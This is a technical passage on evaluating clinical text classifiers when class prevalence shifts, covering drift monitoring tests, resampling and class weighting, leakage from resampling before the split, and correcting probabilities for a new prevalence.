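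Somebody then has to read the 42 missed reports. Perhaps 30 describe mix-ups that staff caught before any harm, which the benchmark left out, and a second reader decides that another eight don't describe mix-ups at all. Without those eight, recall is 58 of 92, or 63%. The second reader should also check a sample of the reports that the classifier got right, because rechecking only its errors can raise its score but not lower it.

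The split of 0.16 and 0.04 depends on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator first applies the hospital's error rates to the balanced mix, macro-F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.77, and the change in class mix then lowers it to 0.68, so the two causes look about equal. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here that gives about 0.13 for the class mix and 0.07 for the change in error rates. Comparing recalls avoids the problem because each recall involves only one class.

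*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance differently, into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It does this by comparing the model's errors on the kinds of input that both populations share. This suits many problems, but it can spread the effect of a change in prevalence over both parts. When a disease becomes more common, the mix of notes changes, and so does the chance that an ambiguous note describes a true case.

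### What changes within a class, and how it shows

Each common cause leaves a different trace:

| Cause | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark contains only clear-cut cases | Errors gather on hedged or mild cases, even at the hospital that supplied the benchmark | Score the doubtful notes separately |
| Another hospital's style | Recall falls at the new site and holds at the old one | Test on notes from both sites and the same months |
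| New templates | Scores jump on the day a form goes live, often in one department | Plot scores by week and department |
| Changed coding | The texts and scores look the same, but the labels differ | Relabel old notes under the new rule |
| Annotators label differently when cases are rare | The classifier and the annotators disagree mostly on borderline notes | Relabel benchmark and clinic notes in one shuffled batch |

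Performance may also drop at another hospital because its patients differ. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to identify external patients who resemble those in the development data. Conventional validation can make a clinical model look unfit for use at another hospital, and scoring it separately on the matched patients can change that conclusion. In every setting tested, error grew as patients became less similar to the development group. Someone evaluating a text classifier could do much the same by separately scoring notes from the departments that the benchmark covered.

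*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), a study of pathology images, compares several explanations for the failure. It trains a model to tell the new hospital's slides from the old ones, re-estimates the prevalence, and reweights the old cases to match the new case mix. It also measures how far the scores have moved within each true class, which takes little effort with text. If scores have risen for true non-cases but not changed for true cases, the problem is false alarms, and the evaluator knows to read the notes of the high-scoring non-cases.

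### Clear cases, and why sensitivity moves with prevalence

Medical researchers encountered the problem of clear-cut cases long before text classifiers existed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies that recruit patients and controls separately tend to include "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies, which found that this design overstated performance threefold.

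That figure is based on the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a case divided by the odds that it flags a non-case. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ratio of 171. If its true sensitivity and specificity were 83% and 92%, the ratio would be about a third of that, and precision at 1% prevalence would be 9.5% instead of 15%.

Sensitivity and specificity also differ between clinics where nobody has hand-picked the cases. Many diagnoses depend on a cutoff in a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar for diabetes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* calculates what happens when the population average shifts but the cutoff stays the same. When the average is low, the disease is rare and most cases lie just above the cutoff, where a test easily misses them. Most non-cases lie well below it, so the test seldom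 flags them. Lower prevalence therefore goes with lower sensitivity and higher specificity, and each varied by about 30% in these calculations.

Published results show the same pattern. Among 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, tests in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting a true case, and about half the odds of correctly ruling out a non-case, compared with tests in the lowest quarter. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity where disease is common, those ratios would mean about 86% and 98% where it is rare. Precision at 1% prevalence would then be about 26%, higher than the 15% that the formula predicts from the original figures. Prevalence tends to change along with the severity of illness, how patients arrive and the quality of the reference diagnosis, and doesn't itself cause these differences.

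A benchmark with easy non-cases overstates specificity, while one whose non-cases come from people already suspected of having the condition understates it. The balanced set of tweets about medicines, which had deliberately confusing non-cases, also understated specificity.

A label's accuracy does not always change with prevalence. *Administrative database code accuracy did not vary notably with changes in disease prevalence* (van Walraven, English and Austin, 2016) reports this result for diagnostic codes tested against patients' known true status. Earlier mathematical work had predicted that accuracy would vary for tests that split a continuous measure in two. A text classifier could resemble either the diagnostic codes or these tests, depending on whether its classes shade into one another.

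### When annotators rarely see a case

The people who label a natural-prevalence set see far fewer cases than those who label a balanced one, and this may change their judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets missed. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts also became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were scarce, but medical staff without that expertise reported them more readily. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each item if they were right. Annotators rarely get such feedback. These experiments used images, though, and reading notes may be different.

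Wrongly marking non-cases as cases distorts measured sensitivity more than missing true cases does. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 10,000 notes, 100 of them true cases, and the annotators wrongly mark another 50 as cases. If the classifier flags 5% of those 50, the same rate as for other non-cases, it appears to find about 92 of 150 cases. Its measured sensitivity is then 62%, although the annotators mislabelled only 0.5% of the notes. If the annotators instead miss a fifth of the true cases at random, measured sensitivity stays at 90%, but about 18 correct flags count as false alarms and measured precision falls from 15% to 12%.

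### Judgemental language in two kinds of clinical note

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes*, report a drop that class proportions can hardly explain. They extracted short passages around 55 words that can carry a judgement about a patient, such as "noncompliant" and "pleasant". Three clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. Of these passages, 1,015 came from obstetric notes in New York and 275 from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from Boston.

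GatorTron, a language model pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned on obstetric passages, did best on the obstetric test passages, with a macro-F1 of 0.96. Its macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV was 0.66. Landi and colleagues call this a 44% drop, but it is 31% by their scores.

| | Obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 60% |
| Privileging | 26.9% | 12.7% |
| Stigmatising | 18.7% | 26.9% |
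| Macro-F1 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Average recall | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Average precision | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Only about 14% of the passages would have to change class to turn one mix into the other, compared with 39% for the balanced and natural orthopaedic notes. The paper doesn't include the confusion table needed for a full forecast, but its average recall of 0.97 means that the miss rates of the three classes add up to about ten percentage points. Even if all those misses were neutral passages labelled as privileging, the worst arrangement for the rarest class, macro-F1 at the MIMIC-IV mix would be about 0.92. The rest of the fall, from 0.92 to 0.66, must have another cause. Chance is an unlikely one, since the 95% interval for the MIMIC-IV score runs from 0.60 to 0.72.

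Some words have different meanings in the two collections. In the obstetric notes, "difficult" was a neutral description of a delivery, while in MIMIC-IV it was a stigmatising description of a patient who gave a poor history. The clinicians always marked "angry" as stigmatising in the obstetric passages but sometimes as neutral in the MIMIC-IV passages, and the model often missed such changes. Many of its remaining errors came from psychiatric evaluations. Landi and colleagues conclude that medical specialty matters more than the hospital, though they acknowledge that the effects of the two are hard to separate because they compared one specialty in New York with a mixture in Boston.

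The sampling method probably added to the drop. The obstetric passages were a random sample of all matches, so common words dominated, and one word supplied 127 of the passages. The MIMIC-IV set had five passages for each of the 55 words, including 13 words that never occurred in the obstetric notes. A random sample of matches from the same hospital might have given a higher score.

The MIMIC-IV passages also seem to be harder in themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given only instructions and no training on either set, scored 0.78 on the obstetric passages and 0.60 on MIMIC-IV when told which word to judge. Unfamiliarity with the new specialty can't explain that drop, because the model hadn't been trained on the obstetric passages either. Label disagreement might explain part of it. The three annotators agreed well on the 100 passages they all labelled, but those were all obstetric,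 so their agreement on the psychiatric ones is unknown.

### Watching a classifier without labels

A deployed classifier's flags and scores are available immediately, but true labels arrive late or never. Lipton and colleagues show that comparing the distribution of predicted labels between two periods is a valid test for a change in class proportions, provided the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. The test's power depends on how well the classifier separates the classes.

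The simplest version compares the share of notes flagged. With equal windows, a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, the number of notes per window is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. For a clinic that normally flags 8% of its notes:

| Share flagged rises to | Notes needed per window |
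|---|---|
| 9% | 12,200 |
| 10% | 3,200 |
| 12% | 880 |
| 16% | 260 |

A department that writes 200 notes a day would need 16 days to collect 3,200. The formula also assumes the notes are independent, so the window has to be longer if many come from the same patients. A clinic that ran the test every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year.

Another option is to compare all the scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. With *n* notes in each window, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.034 for 3,200 notes. A rise in flags from 8% to 10% produces a gap of only 0.02 at the threshold, so unless the scores differ more elsewhere, the test needs more than 9,000 notes per window to detect it. But it can detect changes that don't move scores across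 the threshold, such as scores for ordinary notes drifting from 0.1 to 0.3 after a new template is introduced.

Tests on a classifier's scores can miss changes in its inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested monitors on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Tests on the classifier's scores were best at detecting changes in prevalence, but they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among the chest X-rays and, with 250 exams, a quarter of changes in mammography scanner. Tests on general image features caught most of the sex and scanner changes, but fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

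### Why an alarm can't name its cause

Suppose a clinic's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the share of notes it flags rises from 8% to 10%. Either of these changes would produce that rise:

| | Before | More true cases | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.5% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 7.1% |
| Share flagged | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 40% | 53% | 32% |

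The classifier flags the same number of notes in the last two columns, but it has become more useful in one and less useful in the other. Other combinations of changes could leave the flag rate where it started. If prevalence doubled to 7.1% while sensitivity fell to about 47%, perhaps because busy doctors wrote shorter notes during an outbreak, the classifier would still flag 8% of notes, but missed cases would rise from about 35 to about 370 in every 10,000 notes.

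Interpreting an alarm therefore requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) formally states the two main ones. If the inputs within each class have not changed, any deviation means that the class proportions have changed. If the overall distribution of inputs has not changed, the same deviation means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption holds.

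Roschewitz and colleagues can partly tell the causes apart without labels. They estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resample the reference images to match it, and compare image features again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence, and if it remains, they conclude that the images have changed. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence changes with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it also identified 85% of cases where both prevalence and the images had changed.

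This is encouraging, but the experiments included no text, and they changed prevalence by resampling, which guarantees that the images within each class stay the same. A new heading on every note would probably register as changed input even if it didn't affect the classifier's predictions, and a new coding rule wouldn't change the notes.

A small labelled audit is more direct. In the example above, reading 200 flagged notes would turn up about 106 true cases if prevalence had risen, and about 64 if false alarms had risen instead. The 95% intervals for the share of true cases, roughly 46% to 60% and 26% to 39%, don't overlap. The clinic should also read some unflagged notes, because an audit of flagged notes alone can't detect a fall in sensitivity.

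With enough labels, an analyst can run a formal test. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) measures the total difference between two labelled datasets and shows that it is the sum of the difference in class proportions and the average difference within classes. To test for a difference within classes, the analyst trains a model to predict whether a labelled note came from the benchmark or the clinic, then repeatedly shuffles the notes' origins among notes of the same class. If the difference estimated with the model is larger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, the analyst concludes that the texts within classes have changed. The test controls its false-alarm rate, but with only a dozen true cases it can easily miss a real change.

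A detected change may be harmless. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examined which parts of an X-ray most influenced a classifier's output. These patterns shifted between hospitals, but the direction of the shift depended on the radiographic finding and the type of model, so the shift alone did not show whether decisions had become less reliable.

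### Hypothesis tests as a monitoring plan

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose replacing occasional manual checks with a fixed sequence of statistical tests. In a review they cite, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

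The first step is to test whether the inputs, the class proportions or the relation between inputs and labels changed between two periods. Standard tests can't examine that relation directly, so Dolin and colleagues suggest testing the class proportions first and, if those are stable, testing inputs and labels together. If both may have changed, they recommend testing the inputs separately within each class.

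If the change is significant, the next step is to test performance, which requires labels. The hospital decides beforehand how large a drop it will tolerate, and the test checks whether the actual drop exceeds that margin. Another version checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. If performance has declined, the last step is to find the patients most affected, since an average can hide a failure in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops tests that look for subgroups with a large decline and then for variables that could explain it.

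A margin prevents alarms over trivial changes, but testing against it requires many labelled cases. Suppose a hospital wants sensitivity to stay above 85% and it has fallen to 80%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 340 true cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 1% prevalence, annotators would have to read about 34,000 random notes to find that many. Dolin and colleagues treat this shortage of labels as an open problem. They suggest choosing more cleverly which records to label, or using stand-ins such as billing codes, which have their own errors.

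Their plan leaves out large language models, for which they note further problems such as changing prompts and answers that vary from run to run. It also has a weakness for any classifier, because it tests performance only after a data test has detected a change. In the outbreak example, a monitor that tracked only the share of notes flagged would have raised no alarm while the classifier missed half the cases. A hospital can guard against this by labelling a fixed number of flagged and unflagged notes every month, whether or not there has been an alarm.

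## Choosing the class mix and the loss for training

If an audit traces a classifier's errors to its training, the developer can retrain it after deciding what share of the training texts each class should have and how much each kind of error should count. Both choices change the prior that the model learns, and therefore what its scores mean.

Most text classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the log score from an earlier section. For each training text, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. A well-trained model's probabilities therefore match the class mix of its training set, so training at natural proportions gives the right prior for the clinic.

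Training at natural prevalence also makes rare classes hard to learn. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training notes are cases. A model that gives every note a 1% chance has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for one that gives every note 50%. The loss is over nine tenths lower, but the model hasn't learned to tell cases from non-cases. A model trained on this mix will score few notes above 0.5, so at that threshold it may miss most cases even if it ranks the notes well. Lowering the threshold fixes the missed cases, but it can't make up for having only 100 cases to learn from.

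Rebalancing the training set changes the model's scores predictably. Raising the share of cases from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds the model assigns to each note by 99, so a note with a true 5% chance of being a case scores 84%.

### Dropping or copying texts

Undersampling drops texts from the common class at random. In the example, balancing the classes would mean discarding 9,800 of the 9,900 non-cases. This systematically changes only the prior, and the next section explains how to undo that change. But the model trains on far fewer kinds of non-case, and non-cases cause the false alarms.

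*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested rebalancing on five public datasets with two kinds of model built from decision trees. On a dataset with 70 non-cases per case, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this mainly to the small training sets that undersampling leaves. But it also reports that a formula that only restores the original prior corrects the calibration, so the changed prior probably caused much of the increase.

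Oversampling copies texts from the rare class, here 99 times each. It produces the same prior as undersampling but keeps every non-case. A large model may memorise the wording of the 100 repeated notes and then give low scores to cases that other clinicians have worded differently.

### Making new cases

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates cases instead of copying them. It represents each text as a list of numbers, picks a case xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ among the other cases (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point between them:

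x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Interpolating between two patients, as SMOTE does, makes sense for blood pressure, since a value halfway between two readings is also a possible reading. It makes less sense for text represented as word counts, because averaging two reports combines half of each report's counts, and no radiologist would write the result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) left SMOTE out of its text experiments for a similar reason.

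Word-count data also has thousands of columns, and SMOTE does badly on data with that many. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of the method by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), cites a study of data with many columns in which SMOTE helped most classifiers less than random undersampling did. SMOTE changes the cases themselves as well as their share of the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that, for this reason, the formula that corrects for undersampling does not work after SMOTE.

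Paraphrasing produces new examples that are still text. The simplest version replaces words with synonyms, which is risky in clinical notes. For example, replacing "negative" with "bad" in "CT negative for embolism" could make a non-case read like a case without changing its label.

A language model can write examples that are more varied than copies. In *A Framework for Flexible Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties*, Agarwal, Searle and colleagues (2025) prompted Mistral 7B, a small open model, with ten real examples, eight from rare classes, and checked its output by hand. They kept synthetic text below 5% of the data, so the class prior hardly changed. Adding enough to equalise the classes would shift the prior as much as copying does, and most rare-class examples would then be in the language model's style.

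### Changing the loss

A developer can also leave the texts alone and change how much each one counts. With class weights, the loss for a text of class y is

−w_y × log p_y

where p_y is the probability the model gave to class y. Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, describe three ways to set the weights. Here N is the number of training texts, K the number of classes, N_k the number of texts in class k, and f_k its share.

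| Method | Weight for class k | Case weight ÷ non-case weight, 100 cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse frequency | N ÷ (K × N_k) | 99 |
| Median frequency | median share ÷ f_k | 99 |
| Effective number | proportional to (1 − β) ÷ (1 − β^N_k) | 10.5 if β = 0.999 |

Giving each case 99 times the weight of a non-case changes the total loss exactly as including 99 copies of it would, so both methods produce a 50% prior. The effective-number formula assumes that each extra text of a common class adds less than the one before, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades. At β = 0.999, its weights produce a prior of about 10%.

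Focal loss, developed for finding objects in images, reduces the weight of texts that the model already classifies well:

−α_y × (1 − p_y)^γ × log p_y

Under focal loss with γ = 2, a text whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while one at 0.5 keeps 25%, so thousands of obvious non-cases have little influence on training. But the true probabilities no longer minimise the loss. With γ = 2 and equal values of α, the best score for a note with a true 5% chance of being a case is 25%, and for a note with a true 95% chance it is 75%. Focal loss moves scores towards 50% but not across it, so γ alone does not make a perfectly trained model flag more notes at a threshold of 0.5. The α values shift the prior in the same way as class weights.

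Logit adjustment puts the prior into the formula. A neural network produces a raw score, or logit, f_k for each class. During training, the method adds the logarithm of the class's share π_k:

loss = −log [exp(f_y + τ log π_y) ÷ sum over classes k of exp(f_k + τ log π_k)]

The factor τ is usually 1. The added term supplies the prior, so the network's scores only have to reflect the evidence in the text. In use, the classifier gives probabilities for the natural class mix if the term is kept, or for equally common classes if it is dropped.

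The table compares the methods, assuming a perfectly trained model, 100 cases in 10,000 notes, and a note with a true 5% chance of being a case.

| Training method | Prior behind the scores | Score for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1% | 5% |
| Undersampling or oversampling to equal classes | 50% | 84% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 50% | 84% |
| Effective-number weights, β = 0.999 | 10% | 36% |
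| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1%, but squeezed towards 50% | 25% |
| Logit adjustment, term dropped | 50% | 84% |
| Logit adjustment, term kept | 1% | 5% |

SMOTE has no fixed figure because the result depends on how far the synthetic cases differ from real ones.

### The evidence of harm to risk estimates

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two sets of simulations that tested how rebalancing affects predicted risks. In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated logistic regression with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. All three methods strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome without improving how well the model ranked patients. Changing the threshold balanced sensitivity and specificity just as well. Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning models and found that models trained without rebalancing were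 always at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones. Standard recalibration could not fully correct the rebalanced models' predicted risks.

Andersen and colleagues then tested real data. They took ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes as rare as 1.85%, and invited the developers of published models to retrain them with equal classes, without changing the test data. AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. That is a large increase for rare outcomes, since predicting the average risk for every patient would score only 0.044 at a prevalence of 4.6%.

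Some evidence supports rebalancing. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that SMOTE raised ECE by only 0.009 on average, and that a single recalibration step cut ECE by up to 66% with almost no loss in ranking performance. This conflicts with Carriero's simulations on whether recalibration is enough, though the two studies used different data and models. Intharah and colleagues describe an independent benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, which favoured oversampling. With a support vector machine, for instance, SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include class weights, tuned thresholds or the strongest kinds of model.

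In tests by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity at one threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC. With strong models, a tuned threshold beat SMOTE even on the single-threshold measure. This suggests that much of SMOTE's apparent benefit comes from moving the threshold.

Chen and colleagues object that van den Goorbergh's study tested only logistic regression on tables of numbers, with a threshold of 0.5. The threshold objection is weak, because the study's point was that moving the threshold has the same effect as rebalancing the classes. The objection about data is stronger. A logistic regression on seven measurements has little to learn beyond the weight of each, but a neural network reading notes also has to learn which phrases matter, and counting rare cases more heavily in training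 may give them more influence on what it learns.

### What rebalancing did to clinical text classifiers

The most extensive test of training mixes on clinical text is the Dutch radiology study by Olthof and colleagues. They made 84 training sets from limb reports by combining 100 to 700 positives with 100 to 1,200 negatives, in steps of 100. They made another 45 sets from chest reports, with at most 283 positives. They trained four kinds of neural network on every set and tested them on the same held-out reports (36% positive for limbs, 16% for chests). The table shows how each measure correlated with the share of positives in training.

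| Measure on the fixed test set | Limb reports | Chest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Specificity | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| Precision | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| Share of unflagged reports that are truly negative | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| F1 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

In the paper's results, precision fell as the share of positives in training rose. The arithmetic also predicts a fall, although the paper's discussion section states that precision rose. More positives in training raise the prior the model learns, so it flags more reports and a larger share of the flags are false. AUROC hardly changed, which fits a model whose scores shift while it ranks reports about equally well.

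These correlations mix the effects of class proportions and training-set size. The chest set with the highest share of positives, 74%, had only 383 reports, while the largest sets were mostly negative. A correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so F1 could still peak at an intermediate mix even though its correlations were near zero. Of the four networks, only BERT was pretrained on a large body of text, and its performance varied least with the mix and size of the training set. For the networks as a group, precision and specificity improved up to about 800 to 1,000 training reports and then levelled off.

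Chaturvedi, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Size in Natural Language Processing within Healthcare Research*, varied both the number of notes and the class mix. They trained nine kinds of classifier on American critical-care notes to recognise patients with a diagnosis code for high blood pressure, and then for diabetes. They planned mixes from 99/1 to 50/50 and tabulated results from 90/10 to 50/50. The table shows the blood pressure results for logistic regression on 5,000 notes, with an added column for a rule that always picks the larger class.

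| Class mix | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1 of always picking the larger class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 80/20 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 70/30 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 60/40 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 50/50 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The most skewed mix has the highest weighted F1 but the lowest AUROC. The test notes always had the same mix as the training notes, so each row tests a different population and the F1 scores can't be compared across rows. With only 200 notes at 90/10, logistic regression reached a weighted F1 of 0.91 but an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

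The improvement in AUROC probably comes from having more examples of the rare class. In a set of 5,000 notes, a 50/50 mix has 2,500 notes from that class and a 90/10 mix has 500. A team labelling 5,000 notes may therefore improve AUROC by seeking out more cases. Discarding already labelled non-cases would balance the mix without adding any cases.

Finding tweets that mention medicines is harder, because only about 0.2% of the tweets do. In *Addressing Extreme Imbalance for Detecting Medications Mentioned in Twitter User Timelines*, Weissenbacher, Rawal and colleagues trained BERT on tweets in their natural mix, on the older balanced tweets, or on one and then the other. In some versions, a dictionary of drug names filtered the tweets before BERT classified them. The test set comes from the later competition and has 131 positive tweets, and the scores are averages over three runs.

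| Training | Dictionary filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Balanced | No | 17% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Natural | Yes | 93% | 46% | 0.61 |
| Balanced, then natural | No | 83% | 69% | 0.75 |
| Balanced | Yes | 88% | 73% | 0.79 |
| Natural, then balanced | Yes | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |

Balanced training alone gave the most false alarms, as it did for Kusuri. A higher threshold would have removed only some of them, because the model was trained on few ordinary tweets. The dictionary filter again removed most of the false alarms, and the row for balanced training with the filter matches the competition baseline described earlier.

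The filter may harm a naturally trained model less than the 46% recall in the table suggests. The dictionary misses about 32 of the 131 positive tweets, and natural training found 28 fewer positive tweets with the filter than without it. If the same model had produced both results, it would have found nearly all the mentions that the dictionary misses but only about 60% of those the dictionary matches. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation for the low recall.

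The best F1 on this test set is 0.80. The 0.838 in the paper's abstract comes from an older test set with only 77 positive tweets. The simpler combination of balanced training and a filter did almost as well as the best and took much less annotation time, because annotators can label 30 to 40 preselected tweets a minute but need hours for each whole timeline. The developers still needed the natural timelines to find out that balanced training failed without the filter.

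Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 18,400 sentences from published case reports, about 9% of which describe a drug's side effect. They chose each model's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, so a better F1 can't come from a moved threshold alone. The table shows BERT's averages over five runs.

| Training method | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 0.743 | 0.970 | 0.800 |
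| Undersampling | 0.720 | 0.960 | 0.727 |
| Oversampling | 0.780 | 0.953 | 0.783 |
| Class weights | 0.758 | 0.971 | 0.810 |
| Training directly for F1 | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.737 |

Oversampling improved F1 by 0.037, but the standard deviation of F1 between runs was about 0.03, and every run used the same 171 positive test sentences. Models trained with oversampling or directly for F1 also ranked the sentences less well overall. Class weights were the only method that did not lower any of the three scores. No method beat natural proportions for an older type of network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results don't address the main objection to rebalancing.

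Agarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from a London hospital trust to decide whether a mentioned condition is present, whether it belongs to the patient or a relative, and when it occurred. Only 75 of nearly 9,000 mentions concerned a relative. Using synthetic examples along with class weights raised recall for the rare classes but not macro-F1, and often worsened results on the common class. Training first on a small, roughly balanced subset with strong class weights, then on all the data with weaker ones, did better. Combining this two-phase training with synthetic examples worked best, raising recall for rare classes by up to 16% and macro-F1 by up to 11%. With so few mentions of relatives, a handful of test examples could account for much of the gain on that class.

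The two-phase order is the reverse of what has worked for images. Intharah and colleagues cite image studies in which networks did better when rebalancing began late in training, or when only the final classification layer was trained on balanced samples. Nobody has settled which order works better for clinical text.

If a clinic will use the scores as probabilities, a sensible starting point is to train on the natural class proportions and choose the threshold on data with natural prevalence. Class weights are the next thing to try, because they discard no data and their effect on the prior is known. Undersampling is hard to justify unless computation is limited. If the rare class has only a few dozen examples, finding more is likely to help more than any change to the loss.

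### Resampling before the split

Many published gains from rebalancing come from the mistake, described earlier, of balancing the data before splitting them. If a developer makes ten copies of each of 100 cases and then assigns 80% of all texts to training at random, the chance that none of the other nine copies of a test text is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. SMOTE leaks less obviously, by placing synthetic training cases between real cases that later end up in the test set. A language model can also leak if its prompts include test notes.

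Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 randomly drawn studies that applied resampling, in medicine and other fields. In 46 of them, the researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, so the scores came from resampled test data. In 41, the researchers reported resampling only the training data, and in the other 23 they did not say. The review also cites an investigation of more than 20 studies predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the investigators split the data before oversampling.

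Pottipati and Polamreddy (2026), in *Clinical Domain Classification from Medical Transcriptions*, report a score that seems to result from this mistake. They sorted 5,013 sample transcriptions into 40 categories, from surgery (1,105 transcriptions) to hospice care (6). BERT's F1 was 0.20 on the original data and 0.996 after SMOTE equalised the classes.

According to the paper, the researchers both trained and tested the models on the balanced datasets, so the 0.996 does not measure performance on real transcriptions. If SMOTE raised every category to 1,105 examples, about 89% of the resulting 44,200 were synthetic, including 1,099 of the 1,105 for hospice care. The paper does not describe how the researchers separated training from test data, so a leak is unproven, but the size of the hospice care category suggests one. With the usual five neighbours, SMOTE needs at least six examples of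 a class, and hospice care has exactly six, so SMOTE would have failed at that setting if the researchers had first set even one aside for testing.

The change in class mix can't explain the jump alone, because it leaves recall within each class unchanged, and BERT's accuracy on the original data was only 22%. Better learning is also an implausible explanation for near-perfect scores, because the categories overlap. A transcription of a knee operation, for example, could belong under "Surgery" or "Orthopedic". Synthetic neighbours in both the training and test sets would explain the result, including why a method that copies the label of the most similar examples rose from 0.20 to 0.81. To check, the researchers could set aside real transcriptions first, apply SMOTE to the rest, and score the models on the ones set aside.

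Pham, Névéol and colleagues (2014), in *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases*, did it in the right order twelve years earlier. From 573 French reports of scans for blood clots, 22% of which described a clot in the lungs, they first set aside 100 at random for testing and left those at their natural proportions. They then tripled the positive reports in the training data and matched the number of negatives to them. They avoided cross-validation, which rotates the test portion through the whole dataset, because copies of the same report could have ended up in both the training and test data.

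On the 100 untouched reports, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.98 for lung clots and 0.80 for unexpected findings that need follow-up, using medical terms that a physician had marked in the reports. With the plain text alone, the same kind of classifier reached 0.91 and 0.37.

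## Correcting probabilities and thresholds for a new prevalence

A classifier trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases gives probabilities that suit a population in which half the notes are cases. A clinic where 2% of notes are cases can correct every score with a short calculation, without retraining, if the texts within each class have the same distribution in the clinic as in the training data.

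### Prior correction

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a text is proportional to how typical the text is of that class, p(x|y), multiplied by how common the class is, p(y). Under label shift only p(y) changes, so the correction divides out the old prevalence and multiplies in the new one:

weight of class y = old probability of y × (new prevalence of y ÷ old prevalence of y)

corrected probability of y = weight of y ÷ sum of the weights of all classes

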